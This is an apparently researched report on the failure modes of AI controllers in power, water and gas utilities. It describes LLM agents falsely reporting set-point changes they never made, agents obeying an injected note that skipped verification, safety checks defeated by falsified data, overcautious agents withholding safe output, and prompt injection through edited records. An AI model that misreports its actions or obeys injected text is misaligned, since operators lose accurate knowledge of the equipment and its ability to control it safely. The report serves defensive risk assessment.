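Learned controllers work fairly well despite random measurement errors. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), learned voltage controllers stayed robust with errors of 0.5 per cent, which is typical of American smart meters, and with errors of 1 per cent. Random errors are as often too high as too low and differ from meter to meter, so they tend to cancel out.

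Errors in a controller's information about the grid are harder to handle. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati et al., 2026) compares the two kinds of error. It tests a controller that cuts solar output, or the demand of car chargers and heat pumps, when a local grid exceeds its limits. The simulation covered a real German grid over a year of synthetic future demand, in quarter-hour steps. The controller could observe and adjust only 10 per cent of the connection points.

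Compared with taking no action, the controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9 per cent, and random measurement errors barely changed that result. Training it on a grid model in which each line's electrical properties were off by a random amount, typically about 5 per cent, hurt its performance more than the measurement errors did, but it still removed most of the violations.

The study covers one grid and includes only random measurement errors. It also leaves out states with voltages more than 20 per cent from normal, on the ground that protection equipment would deal with them. The controller itself depends on one model to detect when the grid is violating a limit. If that model misses a violation, the second model, which selects what to cut, never runs.

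A stuck gauge is harder to handle than a noisy one. If the level gauge in the town's water tank sticks at half full, and the controller starts the pumps only when the level falls to 40 per cent, the pumps stay off and the tank runs dry in four hours. Missing data can have the same effect if software fills the gap with the last good value. A fixed rule would fail in the same way, but an engineer could find the cause quickly because the rule has only one input. A learned model may combine dozens of inputs, and its output may look reasonable even when one of them is wrong.

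### Drift and unfamiliar conditions

Model drift is a loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from the data a model was trained on. If a 60 MW data centre opens and nobody updates the forecasting model, its forecasts can be 60 MW too low every day. At a waterworks, a new brand of coagulant or a replacement pump could make a previously accurate dosing model wrong. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) notes that many forecasting models assume stable conditions and can lose accuracy when conditions change abruptly, as they often do in extreme weather.

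Drift is harder to detect in a dosing model than in a demand forecast. Actual demand is known a day later, but nobody observes what the best dose would have been, and filters downstream may hide a slightly wrong dose until the water becomes difficult to treat. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) includes undetected drift in a checklist of failures that ranges from overheating chips to conflicts between AI agents. Its industry examples are illustrations rather than recorded incidents, but the checklist is a useful reminder that a faulty driver or memory chip can also corrupt a model's output.

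Unfamiliar conditions are more dangerous in closed-loop control. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that an AI system in a new situation may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They did not test this in an experiment.

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) tests a learned grid controller combined with safety software. The software prevented unsafe operation at every load level tried. Its intervention rate stayed near 1 per cent at normal and heavy load but rose sharply at light load, so testing only the busiest hours would have missed the increase. The study provides little evidence about line failures, because the simulation reached a solution in only one of 20 cases. The study also did not test late or corrupted measurements.

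A learned controller can also cause trouble in ordinary conditions if its training goal does not match what the utility needs. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network with 92 demand points, three tanks and two water sources. A language model forecast demand from descriptions of local events, and a learned controller used the forecast to set pumps and valves. Training rewarded low energy use and pressures near 60 pounds per square inch (about 4 bar), and penalized pressures below 20 or above 100. The study compared this system with the simulator's fixed rules and with a learned controller that had no language model.

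| Controller | Violations of minimum pressure (%) | Violations of maximum pressure (%) | Energy (megawatt-hours per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 3.09 | 93.49 | 30.01 |
| Learned controller alone | 17.73 | 19.56 | 2.96 |
| Learned controller with two-hour language-model forecast | 20.46 | 12.99 | 2.03 |
| Learned controller with six-hour language-model forecast | 14.95 | 7.57 | 0.85 |

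The best learned system used far less energy than the fixed rules and kept pressure closer to the target on average. But it let pressure fall below the minimum almost five times as often, and low pressure lets dirty water into the pipes. A utility that looked only at average pressure and energy would have chosen the learned system. The energy saving is probably exaggerated, because the fixed rules exceeded the maximum pressure 93 per cent of the time and so are a weak baseline. Wen and colleagues did not disturb the inputs, so these violations arose without a faulty sensor or an attack.

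### Late answers

A correct answer can be harmful if it arrives late. If an AI assistant had read the state of the Spanish grid at 12:32:00 on 28 April 2025 and taken a minute to reply, its advice would have arrived three seconds after the transformer near Granada tripped and would not have accounted for the trip.

In a closed loop, a late correction can make things worse. Suppose the voltage in a district rises and a controller calculates a command to lower it. If the voltage has already fallen by the time the command arrives, the command pushes it too low. The controller then sends the opposite correction, again too late, and the voltage starts to swing.

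The acceptable delay depends on the equipment. A calculation every few minutes may suit a waterworks, where treatment takes hours. Wen and colleagues consider language models too slow to control pumps and valves directly, which is one reason they use them only for forecasting. CISA and its partners warn that cloud-based SCADA can add delay. Average response time is a poor guide, because a busy server or a broken connection may slow the software just when a storm makes a quick response necessary. A tester needs to know the longest delay and what the equipment does while it waits.

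### False and missed alarms

Many AI components only raise alarms and don't control equipment, but their errors still affect what operators do. Suppose a model checks 100 pumps every 15 minutes, or 9,600 times a day, and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 per cent of checks, which makes 96 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once every ten days, operators receive 960 false alarms for each real one. They could reasonably learn to ignore the model, even though it is right in about 99 per cent of checks.

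The utility could require three alarms in a row before alerting anyone, but this would delay reports of real faults by half an hour. If the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every hundred days. But errors are seldom independent. A dirty sensor that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two.

A missed alarm is dangerous when people assume all is well because no alarm has sounded, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. An AI detector may give no alarm for a fault unlike any in its training data, even when its software is running normally. The risk grows if the utility removes older alarms or sends fewer people to inspect equipment once the detector is in service.

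### Accepting false advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. People may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

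Experts doing their own work seem less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants who knew little about the task and had little stake in the result. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when professionals did work that matched their jobs.

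In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI help improved pathologists' performance overall, but they showed clear automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though the sample may have been too small to detect an effect. Time pressure may also have made the resulting errors more severe.

None of these experiments took place in a utility control room, so the 7 per cent figure can't be assumed to apply there. A pathologist can examine the tissue and form an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion, whereas a grid operator often knows the grid only through software and may have only minutes to decide. Operators can also trust a system too little, and Swissgrid's staff hardly used their tool while it was advisory. Giving operators several options may help. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025)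 describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. The tool gives operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line, so they have to compare them, but all the plans could share a wrong assumption.

AI agents may also misreport their own actions. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change set-points at a working air-handling plant in South Korea that keeps a test chamber very dry. Each agent had to bring the temperature or humidity into a target range. The agents succeeded in 12 of 14 runs, but in at least four runs they reported set-point changes that they had not made. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours and ten minutes, while its messages described five changes and gave readings that appeared to confirm four of them. The agent twice found that the set-point had not moved, and blamed the plant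 both times.

All the commands passed through a separate program with fixed limits, which refused 25 of 61. Fifteen of those were for a set-point the agent had no permission to change, and ten were for changes that were too large. The researchers had not told the agents which set-point they could use, so some refusals reflect trial and error, and a refused command was not necessarily dangerous. The plant was not a utility, and the live runs included no comparison with a conventional controller. But an operator who relied on the agents' messages would sometimes have been wrong about the state of the equipment, so confirmation of a change should come from the control system itself.

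### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can cause many of the same errors. False measurements can make a forecast wrong or cause a controller to take the wrong action, and corrupted training data can cause errors that appear only under certain conditions. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because they may treat text in a document or message as an instruction. Someone without access to the control system may therefore influence an agent by editing a maintenance record that the agent reads.

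A common safeguard is a program that simulates an AI agent's proposed action and blocks it if the result would break a limit. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this safeguard when the program relied on the same data as the agent. The experiment simulated a local grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar plants. Operators had restricted the plants' output, and each of 1,654 requests asked to let some of them export more. A request was safe if voltages stayed within 5 per cent of normal.

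With accurate data, the checking program approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests and refused 3 per cent of safe ones. When a simulated attacker falsified the solar plants' readings, the program approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, even though it included standard tests for bad data. The request and the check both relied on false data about the grid, so their agreement was not evidence that the request was safe.

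Stricter limits worked poorly. With an extra safety margin of 1 per cent, the program still approved 22 per cent of unsafe requests under attack, and it refused every safe one. Xia added a check against customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter, and a small trial change before the full one. These measures reduced unsafe approvals to 3.1 per cent, but the program refused 22 per cent of safe requests when its data were accurate. Unsafe approvals rose to 20 per cent when attackers adapted to the new check, even after Xia closed a loophole that the tests had revealed.

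Ordinary clerical errors also led to unsafe approvals. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong phase (one of the grid's three sets of wires), the original program approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the improved check approved 12 per cent. The customer meters helped less here because their labels came from the same faulty records.

Xia also had three of Anthropic's Claude models decide on requests. When readings were falsified and no check was enforced, a simple script that trusted the data caused a violation every time. The Claude agents caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, because they usually compared the data with the customer meters without being told to. But they caused three violations in 87 unsafe requests when the data included a note that verification was unnecessary, and five in 69 when the phase records were wrong. The agents also wasted solar power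 by being too cautious, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of what was safe to release.

The agents' judgement was encouraging, but the results do not support relying on it as a safety measure. The tests used one family of models and separate snapshots of a single simulated grid. Xia placed every request close to the voltage limit, so error rates would probably be lower in routine operation. However, the real risk could be higher because real attackers might adapt to the agents' habits, which the attackers in the tests did not do.

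A model can also expose a utility to attack while working as intended. It needs data from the control system and perhaps a connection to a vendor's cloud service, and an intruder may be able to use those connections too. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the OT network so that the AI has no standing access to the network. This works well for a model that only forecasts or raises alarms, but a model that changes set-points needs a route back in, which the utility must then defend. The exported data also needs protection, because a central store of operating records can help an attacker plan more precise damage.

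### From one component to a wider failure

*SoK*, an August 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offers a framework for tracing how a problem spreads from its origin to the wider system. It focuses on language models, other large general-purpose models and agents, and divides the risk to infrastructure into five parts. To show how the parts interact, the researchers imagine a transmission operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise on operations.

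| Part of the framework | Question | Role in the grid-assistant scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI? | An attacker uses AI to prepare a targeted manipulation |
| Infiltration pathways | How can a compromise enter through data, models or suppliers? | The attacker corrupts a document source or model update that the assistant relies on |
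| Cross-system propagation | How does the failure spread? | A wrong action strains neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the false information |
| Control authority | Who or what really determines the outcome? | A hurried operator accepts advice that appears to follow procedure |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect, contain and recover from the failure? | Staff diagnose the problem slowly, and responsibility is unclear between vendor and operator |

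In the scenario, the grid is already under stress when the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible diagnostic or switching action. The operator, who has too many alarms and too little information, accepts the recommendation. The action may change protection settings or assumptions about which power stations will run, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Meanwhile, other software picks up the same false information, so correcting the assistant does not correct everything that relied on that information.

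Suppose the assistant wrongly advises the operator to disconnect one of the three power lines. With demand at 780 MW, disconnecting it would use up the safety margin without any visible trouble, but at 840 MW it would black out the city. A contingency analysis before the switching would reveal the danger in both cases, provided it used live measurements and correct records rather than the assistant's summary.

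In a conventional list of attack types, this event would come under prompt injection, data poisoning or supplier compromise. The framework also covers what happens after the attacker gets in, so it shows more places where a utility could stop the failure. Better document control might keep the false advice out, and an enforced check could block the action even if the operator believed the advice. But the framework gives no probabilities, and its focus on security can obscure accidents, such as an outdated manual producing the same bad recommendation.

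Thapa and colleagues present the scenario as an illustration, not as a real incident. Parts of it have some experimental support. Xia's misleading note influenced some agents, and people in other fields sometimes accept false advice. The spread from one system to another has the least evidence. Only 23 of the review's 226 sources address that part of the framework, and the researchers call the evidence sparse because such cascades are hard to observe and verify.

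## Faults that many sites share

The failures traced so far began with one component at one site. Separate utilities can also fail on the same day, with no pipe or wire between them, if their AI depends on the same thing. Ten waterworks on different rivers might all buy a dosing model from one vendor and share:

- the model, which misjudges the same kind of water at every plant;
- the vendor's engineers, who enter the same mistaken dose limit at each site;
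- the cloud service that runs the model, whose outage leaves all ten without new doses;
- a rainfall feed that reports yesterday's rain as today's;
- the update channel, through which a faulty version reaches all ten overnight.

A bad update and a flaw in a shared model can both cause common-cause failures, but at different speeds. The update reaches every site at once. The flaw may cause trouble at one plant in March and at another in May, as each plant's river rises, which leaves time for the first plant to warn the others.

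### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose each of the ten sites fails on a given day with probability 0.001, or about once in three years. If the failures are independent, two particular sites fail on the same day with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Ten sites make 45 pairs, so the probability that two or more fail on the same day is about 0.000045, or about once in 60 years, and all ten would practically never fail together.

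Now suppose a tenth of each site's failures come from a cause that all ten share. Each site still fails with probability 0.001, of which 0.0009 comes from its own faults and 0.0001 from the shared cause. All ten sites therefore fail together with a probability of about 0.0001, or once in 27 years. That is nearly three times as likely as two or more failing together by coincidence. No utility could detect the change from its own records, because each site fails as often as before.

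Engineers call this method the beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, here 0.1. The model assumes that the shared cause disables every member of the group at once, according to PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model*. It also treats the members as identical. The result does not depend on the size of the group, so a vendor that grows from ten sites to a thousand has the same chance of losing them all on a given day, but would lose a hundred times as many.

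The assumption that a shared fault makes every site fail together is often too pessimistic. A dosing model that misjudges snowmelt would fail at plants near mountains but keep working on the coast. More detailed methods, such as the alpha-factor model, give separate probabilities for two, three or more simultaneous failures, but they need more data.

The value of beta matters a great deal:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Daily probability that all ten sites fail | Average interval |
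|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00005 | 55 years |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 27 years |
| 20% | 0.0002 | 14 years |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 5.5 years |

For conventional safety equipment, a tenth is a realistic estimate of the share of failures that have a common cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested shares between 11 and 20 per cent for valves, detectors and transmitters. An industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 per cent. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups.

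Those figures do not cover AI. Copies of a model are identical and will make the same error on the same input, whereas even valves of the same make wear differently. Beta could therefore be well above 20 per cent for sites that run the same model under similar conditions, and an assessor should try several values.

### Looking for shared dependencies

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items failed. Analysts find coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. AI components add more possible similarities, among which Thapa and colleagues include training data and the people who label it, model weights, the documents that a language model searches, software libraries, cloud providers, hardware and update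 channels.

An inventory can record these for each component. The example below covers three imaginary utilities that chose different vendors.

| Dependency | Waterworks | Gas pipeline | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A | B | C |
| Underlying model | X | Y | X |
| Cloud region | East | East | West |
| Weather feed | P | P | P |
| Who installs updates | Vendor, overnight | Utility, by hand | Vendor, overnight |

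Comparing the columns shows that all three utilities depend on weather feed P, and that vendors A and C built their products on the same model. Neither overlap is visible in a single column. A utility that listed only its direct suppliers would miss the shared model. Some vendors may not disclose what their products are built on, and Thapa and colleagues describe the tools for listing AI components as immature.

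For each shared entry, the assessor can then ask what every site would do if it were wrong or if it were missing, and how soon a change would reach all the sites. The last step is to add up the physical effect across the sites. If one cloud service controls three 400 MW battery plants, an N-1 study that removes one plant at a time tests a loss of 400 MW. A cloud outage could remove 1,200 MW, so the study should treat the three plants as a single element.

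Not every similarity between sites needs to be modelled as a common cause of failure. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that uncertainty in this modelling can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure and distort their decisions. Two water plants that buy the same brand of computer screen share a dependency, but a fault in the screen would hardly change a chemical dose.

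### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known failure of a shared update channel came from CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives files describing new attack techniques. CrowdStrike released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to *Holding Statement* (2024), a notice from the grid-equipment supplier GE Vernova to its customers. Computers that loaded the file crashed.

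CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definition file that listed 21 inputs for one type of attack pattern, when the program on each computer supplied only 20. Every earlier pattern of that type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. When one of the new patterns required a specific value, the program tried to read the 21st input, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

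The pattern type had passed a stress test, and CrowdStrike had released four patterns of that type in March and April without trouble. This gave false confidence, because neither the test nor the releases used the field that later caused the failure.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Staff had to restart machines by hand and delete the file, and the number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99 per cent of its usual level until 29 July. CrowdStrike now releases such files to small groups of machines first and lets customers decide when to install them.

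The outage had little effect on power grids. Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart (2024) report in *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* that no electric utility had a physical impact and few had an IT impact. Three large US grid operators, including MISO, told Public Power Current that their grids were running normally. The outage is therefore evidence that one update can disable many organisations at once, but not that it can black out a grid.

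Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but the faulty file was separate from them. A bad update to an AI controller could spread in the same way, and could pass its tests for the same reason, if nobody had tested the conditions that trigger the fault. It would probably take longer to notice, because a crashed computer is obvious within minutes, whereas a dosing model with a bad update would keep sending doses that look reasonable. Its errors would also depend on the local water, so it might fail at four plants out of ten, which would make the common cause harder to recognise.

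### The Virginia load loss of July 2024

Nine days before the CrowdStrike outage, data centres in northern Virginia drawing a total of about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. Neither a faulty update nor utility equipment had disconnected them.

At about 19:00 on 10 July, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Many short circuits clear by themselves, so automatic equipment reconnects a line several times before leaving it disconnected. This short circuit was permanent, so each reconnection caused another one and a further dip in voltage. NERC's *Incident Review* lists six dips in 82 seconds, in which voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

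| Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 15.9 | 58 | One end reconnects; about 1,260 MW of load leaves |
| 21.3 | 50 | The other end reconnects |
| 76.2 | 66 | One end reconnects again |
| 81.7 | 59 | The other end reconnects again |

Data centres have batteries that take over during a voltage dip and usually return the load to the grid within moments. Many also switch to backup power after a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in one minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, so a large block of load disconnected from the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

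With less demand on the grid, frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and voltage to 7 per cent above normal. NERC judged that neither threatened reliability, although operators had to switch off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down. It warned that the risk would grow as data centres expanded. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, later had a similar loss of demand in February 2025 and a far larger one on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW disconnected after a fault on another 230-kilovolt line.

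The 2026 event also began with similar settings and then spread. The first data centres to disconnect drew 2,970 MW, and losing their load raised the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused a second group to disconnect. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports a peak frequency of 60.092 hertz and a recovery time of nine minutes, against a limit of 30. The findings are preliminary, but the sequence resembles the high-voltage cascade in the Iberian blackout.

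NERC (2026) found that planning studies had not predicted the losses of this kind that had occurred since 2022. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station. Each data centre was much smaller than the combined loss, but the three-dip rule made them behave like a single very large customer.

AI did not control any of this, though some data centres run AI. The event is still a closer precedent for AI control than the CrowdStrike outage, because the devices generally worked as their owners intended and each owner had a sensible reason to protect its computers. The analogy is weaker for finding the cause. Owners could tell NERC about the three-dip rule because someone had written it. A learned controller might behave as if it followed such a rule without containing any setting an engineer could read, so investigators would have to discover the rule by experiment.

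### Acting together without a fault

Controllers can also act at the same time when the grid has no fault. A water company with a storage tank can choose when to pump. If 40 companies, each with 5 MW of pumps, use the same forecast that power will be cheapest at 03:00, 200 MW of demand starts at 03:00. Each company's choice is reasonable, but the extra demand may raise the price. If the controllers also follow the live price, they may all stop together, then all start again when the price falls. Spreading the starts at random over an hour would limit the rise in demand to about 3 MW a minute.

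Sharing a forecast can also leave neighbouring grids unable to help each other. Two grids might each run short of power on 5 per cent of days because of forecast errors, and plan to buy from each other when this happens. If their errors are independent, both run short on 0.25 per cent of days, or about once a year. If they use the same forecast and it is wrong for both at once, they run short together on about 18 days a year, when neither has power to sell to the other.

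Two controllers that respond to the same measurement can work against each other even if each works perfectly alone. Suppose the voltage in a district is 4 per cent too high, and two controllers that have each learned to remove the whole error act at the same instant. Together they lower the voltage by 8 per cent, which leaves it 4 per cent too low. Both then raise it, and it returns to 4 per cent too high. With three such controllers, the error doubles at every step, from 4 per cent to 8 to 16, until protective equipment intervenes. If two controllers each removed only half the error, the voltage would settle at once.

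Testing either controller by itself would reveal no fault. If the controllers also keep learning, each adapts to the other's past behaviour while the other is changing, so an adjustment that worked yesterday may overshoot today.

NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes a related scenario, in which corrupted training data makes automated voltage systems move several transformers' tap changers, which adjust voltage, back and forth until customers lose power. In another, attackers overwhelm a widely used control interface and 1,500 MW of solar power disconnects. NERC wrote both as hypothetical examples for a survey. Thapa and colleagues similarly suggest that neighbouring AI protection systems could amplify a disturbance by reacting to each other, which they present as plausible rather than proven. The arithmetic above shows how such swings could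 arise, but not how often real controllers would produce them.

### Diversity and its costs

The obvious defence is to avoid using the same system everywhere. This worked in July 2024 for organisations that also had Mac or Linux computers, which the faulty CrowdStrike file did not affect, according to CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024).

Suppose the ten sites from the earlier calculation split into two groups of five, each with its own model, and the two models share nothing. Each group fails as a whole with probability 0.0001 a day. The operator now loses five sites about once in 14 years, instead of all ten once in 27 years, and almost never loses all ten at once. The average number of site failures stays the same.

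The value of diversity among sites depends on how many simultaneous failures the system can withstand. If each site supplies 100 MW and the grid has 600 MW in reserve, the grid can cover the loss of five sites, but losing ten causes a blackout, so diversity is clearly worthwhile. If the sites are separate waterworks whose towns cannot help one another, ten simultaneous failures may do little more harm than ten on different days, although repair crews and spare parts would run short.

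The second model may also be worse than the first. If it fails on three days in 1,000 instead of one, and half of the ten sites use it, the average number of site failures doubles. The operator then has a lower risk of a rare disaster but more ordinary faults. Two models also need two sets of tests, contracts, updates and staff skills, and give attackers two products to probe. A small utility may understand neither model well. With a single product, a fault discovered at one site can be repaired at all of them.

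Systems with different designs can still share a fault. In Virginia, the three-dip rule could run on either of two battery designs, so buying another design would not have kept a data centre connected. Models from two vendors may likewise share training data or a weather feed and make the same mistake on the same day.

Small differences between sites' settings may not be enough. If half the Virginia data centres had waited for a fourth dip, they would have disconnected five seconds after the others. A limit of five would have kept them connected under this rule, because NERC's timings include no minute with five dips. How much settings need to differ depends on the disturbance, so someone has to study it first.

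An operator can use one good model at all its sites and still reduce the weaknesses they share. Random delays prevent simultaneous starts. Installing an update at one site first limits the damage from faults that appear quickly, as the CrowdStrike fault did, but a trial during a mild week would miss a flaw that appears only in a heatwave. A fixed dose limit in each waterworks' PLC does not depend on the vendor's model, the cloud or the rainfall feed, so it would still protect the plant if all three failed, unless engineers had copied the same wrong limit to every plant.

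## Deciding whether to use AI and how much authority to give it

A utility that never connects an AI component avoids the failures described so far, but it also gives up the component's benefits, which may include preventing failures that people or older software would have caused. To choose well, the utility needs to know what the process requires, whether ordinary automation would provide it, what AI would add, and how much harm the AI's worst credible error would cause.

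### Would ordinary automation do?

CISA and its partners advise owners to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they consider AI, and whether they have the staff and equipment to maintain an AI system. The river waterworks needs to change its dose faster when the water turns cloudy. An engineer could program the operators' dose table into the PLC, which would adjust the dose within minutes without any machine learning.

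A fair test would therefore compare an AI dosing model with the automated table. The model can use acidity and temperature as well as turbidity, which may be the table's only input. K-water's faster response does not show that a model is better, because a programmed table might have been just as quick.

An engineer can check what the model adds by running it and the dosing table on a year of past readings and comparing both with the doses that laboratory tests recommended. If the table comes close enough on 350 days and the model on 358, the model helps on eight days a year. That benefit is large if those days are the worst storms, but very small if the table's errors would have wasted only a few kilograms of coagulant.

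CISA and its partners give a fictional example of such an assessment, for a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner sets targets in advance, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. These targets give the owner grounds to withdraw the tool if it misses them. However, the only risk described in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure could cost far more, especially if the owner had cut inspections because the tool seemed reliable.

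### What AI has improved

Some of the clearest numbers come from forecasting. In the comparison of Texas demand forecasts described earlier, the neural network's average error was about a fifth of linear regression's. For the city with three power lines, the neural network's error would be about 17 MW, within the 20 MW margin, while linear regression's would be about 87 MW, so the better forecast could prevent a blackout. Linear regression is easy to beat, though, so a utility should compare any new model with the forecast it already uses.

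The results for control are harder to interpret. The German grid study compared its controller only with taking no action, and the water-network study used weak fixed rules as its baseline. TC Energy's count of recommendations does not show how much fuel each one saved. None of these results compares AI in live service with well-tuned conventional automation doing the same job. The benefit could be large, but these figures do not show how large.

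Grid operators differ in how soon they expect results from AI. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, expects more accurate forecasts and quicker decisions in critical moments, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes enormous potential that will take time to realise. Six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States compared their plans in September 2024, and most were still exploring possible uses, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024).

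The case for speed is easier to make because slow human action can be dangerous, as it was on the Spanish grid. Since 2022, US rules have required new large gas pipelines to have remote or automatic valves that can isolate a ruptured section within 30 minutes, according to Hammer in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. If a rupture releases 100,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, isolating the section after five minutes instead of 30 prevents about 42,000 cubic metres from escaping.

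A fixed rule can close a pipeline's shutoff valve when the pressure drops quickly. AI might be better at telling a rupture from a large customer starting up. That could prevent some mistaken closures, which cut off everyone downstream. But the utility would have to show that the model did not miss more ruptures than the rule.

### What the worst credible error would cost

The worst credible error is the most harmful outcome that could plausibly follow from the AI's output, given the limits and protections already in place. For the dosing model, it might be a day of badly treated water and a boil-water notice for the town.

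Suppose the model saves $60,000 a year in chemicals compared with the automated table and costs $25,000 a year to run, for a net gain of $35,000. If the worst error would cost $2 million, the model breaks even at an added risk of 1.75 per cent a year, or one such error in 57 years. If a fixed dose limit in the PLC keeps the damage to $200,000, the break-even risk rises to 17.5 per cent a year, or one error in about six years. To get the same benefit without the limit, engineers would have to make the model ten times less likely to fail and prove that they had done so.

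Only the risk that the model adds overall counts, because operators also make mistakes. If the model would prevent a human error that happens once in 50 years and does as much damage as a model failure, the utility can accept another 2 percentage points of annual risk from the model and be no worse off.

This calculation works for losses such as spoiled water and damaged pumps, but a utility should not use it to put a price on people's health. Where an error could injure someone, the utility should first rule out designs that don't meet its safety requirements, then compare the costs of the rest. It should also add up the losses across every site that runs the same model.

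### The record of incidents

A brief search of news and web pages in December 2026 found no documented outage of a power grid, pipeline or water system caused by the utility's own AI. A systematic search of incident databases might still find one. Several related incidents involved AI in other ways:

- An AI coding tool called Kiro contributed to a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, according to OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The outage affected a cost-management service, which is IT, and Amazon blamed user error.
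- Researchers at the security company Forescout used the AI model Claude to help adapt an attack from one PLC to another, and accidentally destroyed hardware. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) notes that people still had to guide the work closely. This was a laboratory test.
- Intruders used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against Mexican government bodies, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. As WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports, Claude identified a gateway to the utility's control equipment as a possible target. The attempt to enter the OT network failed.

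The lack of a known outage caused by AI is weak evidence of safety. Few AI controllers have run for long, and an investigator may record a wrong set-point without asking what produced it. Even a year without an AI-caused outage at all 43 plants in K-water's programme would do little to exclude any annual risk below 7 per cent per plant. At 7 per cent, the company should expect three such outages a year, but it would still have none about 4 per cent of the time.

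### Gartner's forecast

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted on 12 February that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The forecast covers all "cyber-physical systems", which include operational technology (OT), robots and drones. Gartner reasons that modern models are so complex that even their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small configuration change. In its example, a model on a power network misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions. Gartner analyst Wam Voster suggests the cause of a shutdown could be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal.

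The mechanism in Gartner's forecast is plausible. In 2003, relays in Ohio responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit, and in 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike file passed the company's checks. But Gartner's announcement gives no method, probability or past case, and it does not define a shutdown. The forecast is much more likely to come true if an hour's blackout in one region counts than if a whole national grid has to fail. Gartner refers its clients to a fuller report and has a commercial interest in the subject.

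CybersecAsia reports objections from critics, most of them unnamed, who argue that infrastructure failures rarely begin with AI alone and that weak management of automated systems is the more immediate problem. One example is the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown, when the operator stopped the pipeline as a precaution after ransomware hit its IT systems. Darren Guccione, who heads Keeper Security, points to the automated accounts that connect AI to other software and often have more privileges than they need. His company sells products that control such access. Rob Demain of the security company e2e-assure is closer to Gartner's view, and warns that AI could lead to unsafe decisions in OT if its recommendations override manual checks.

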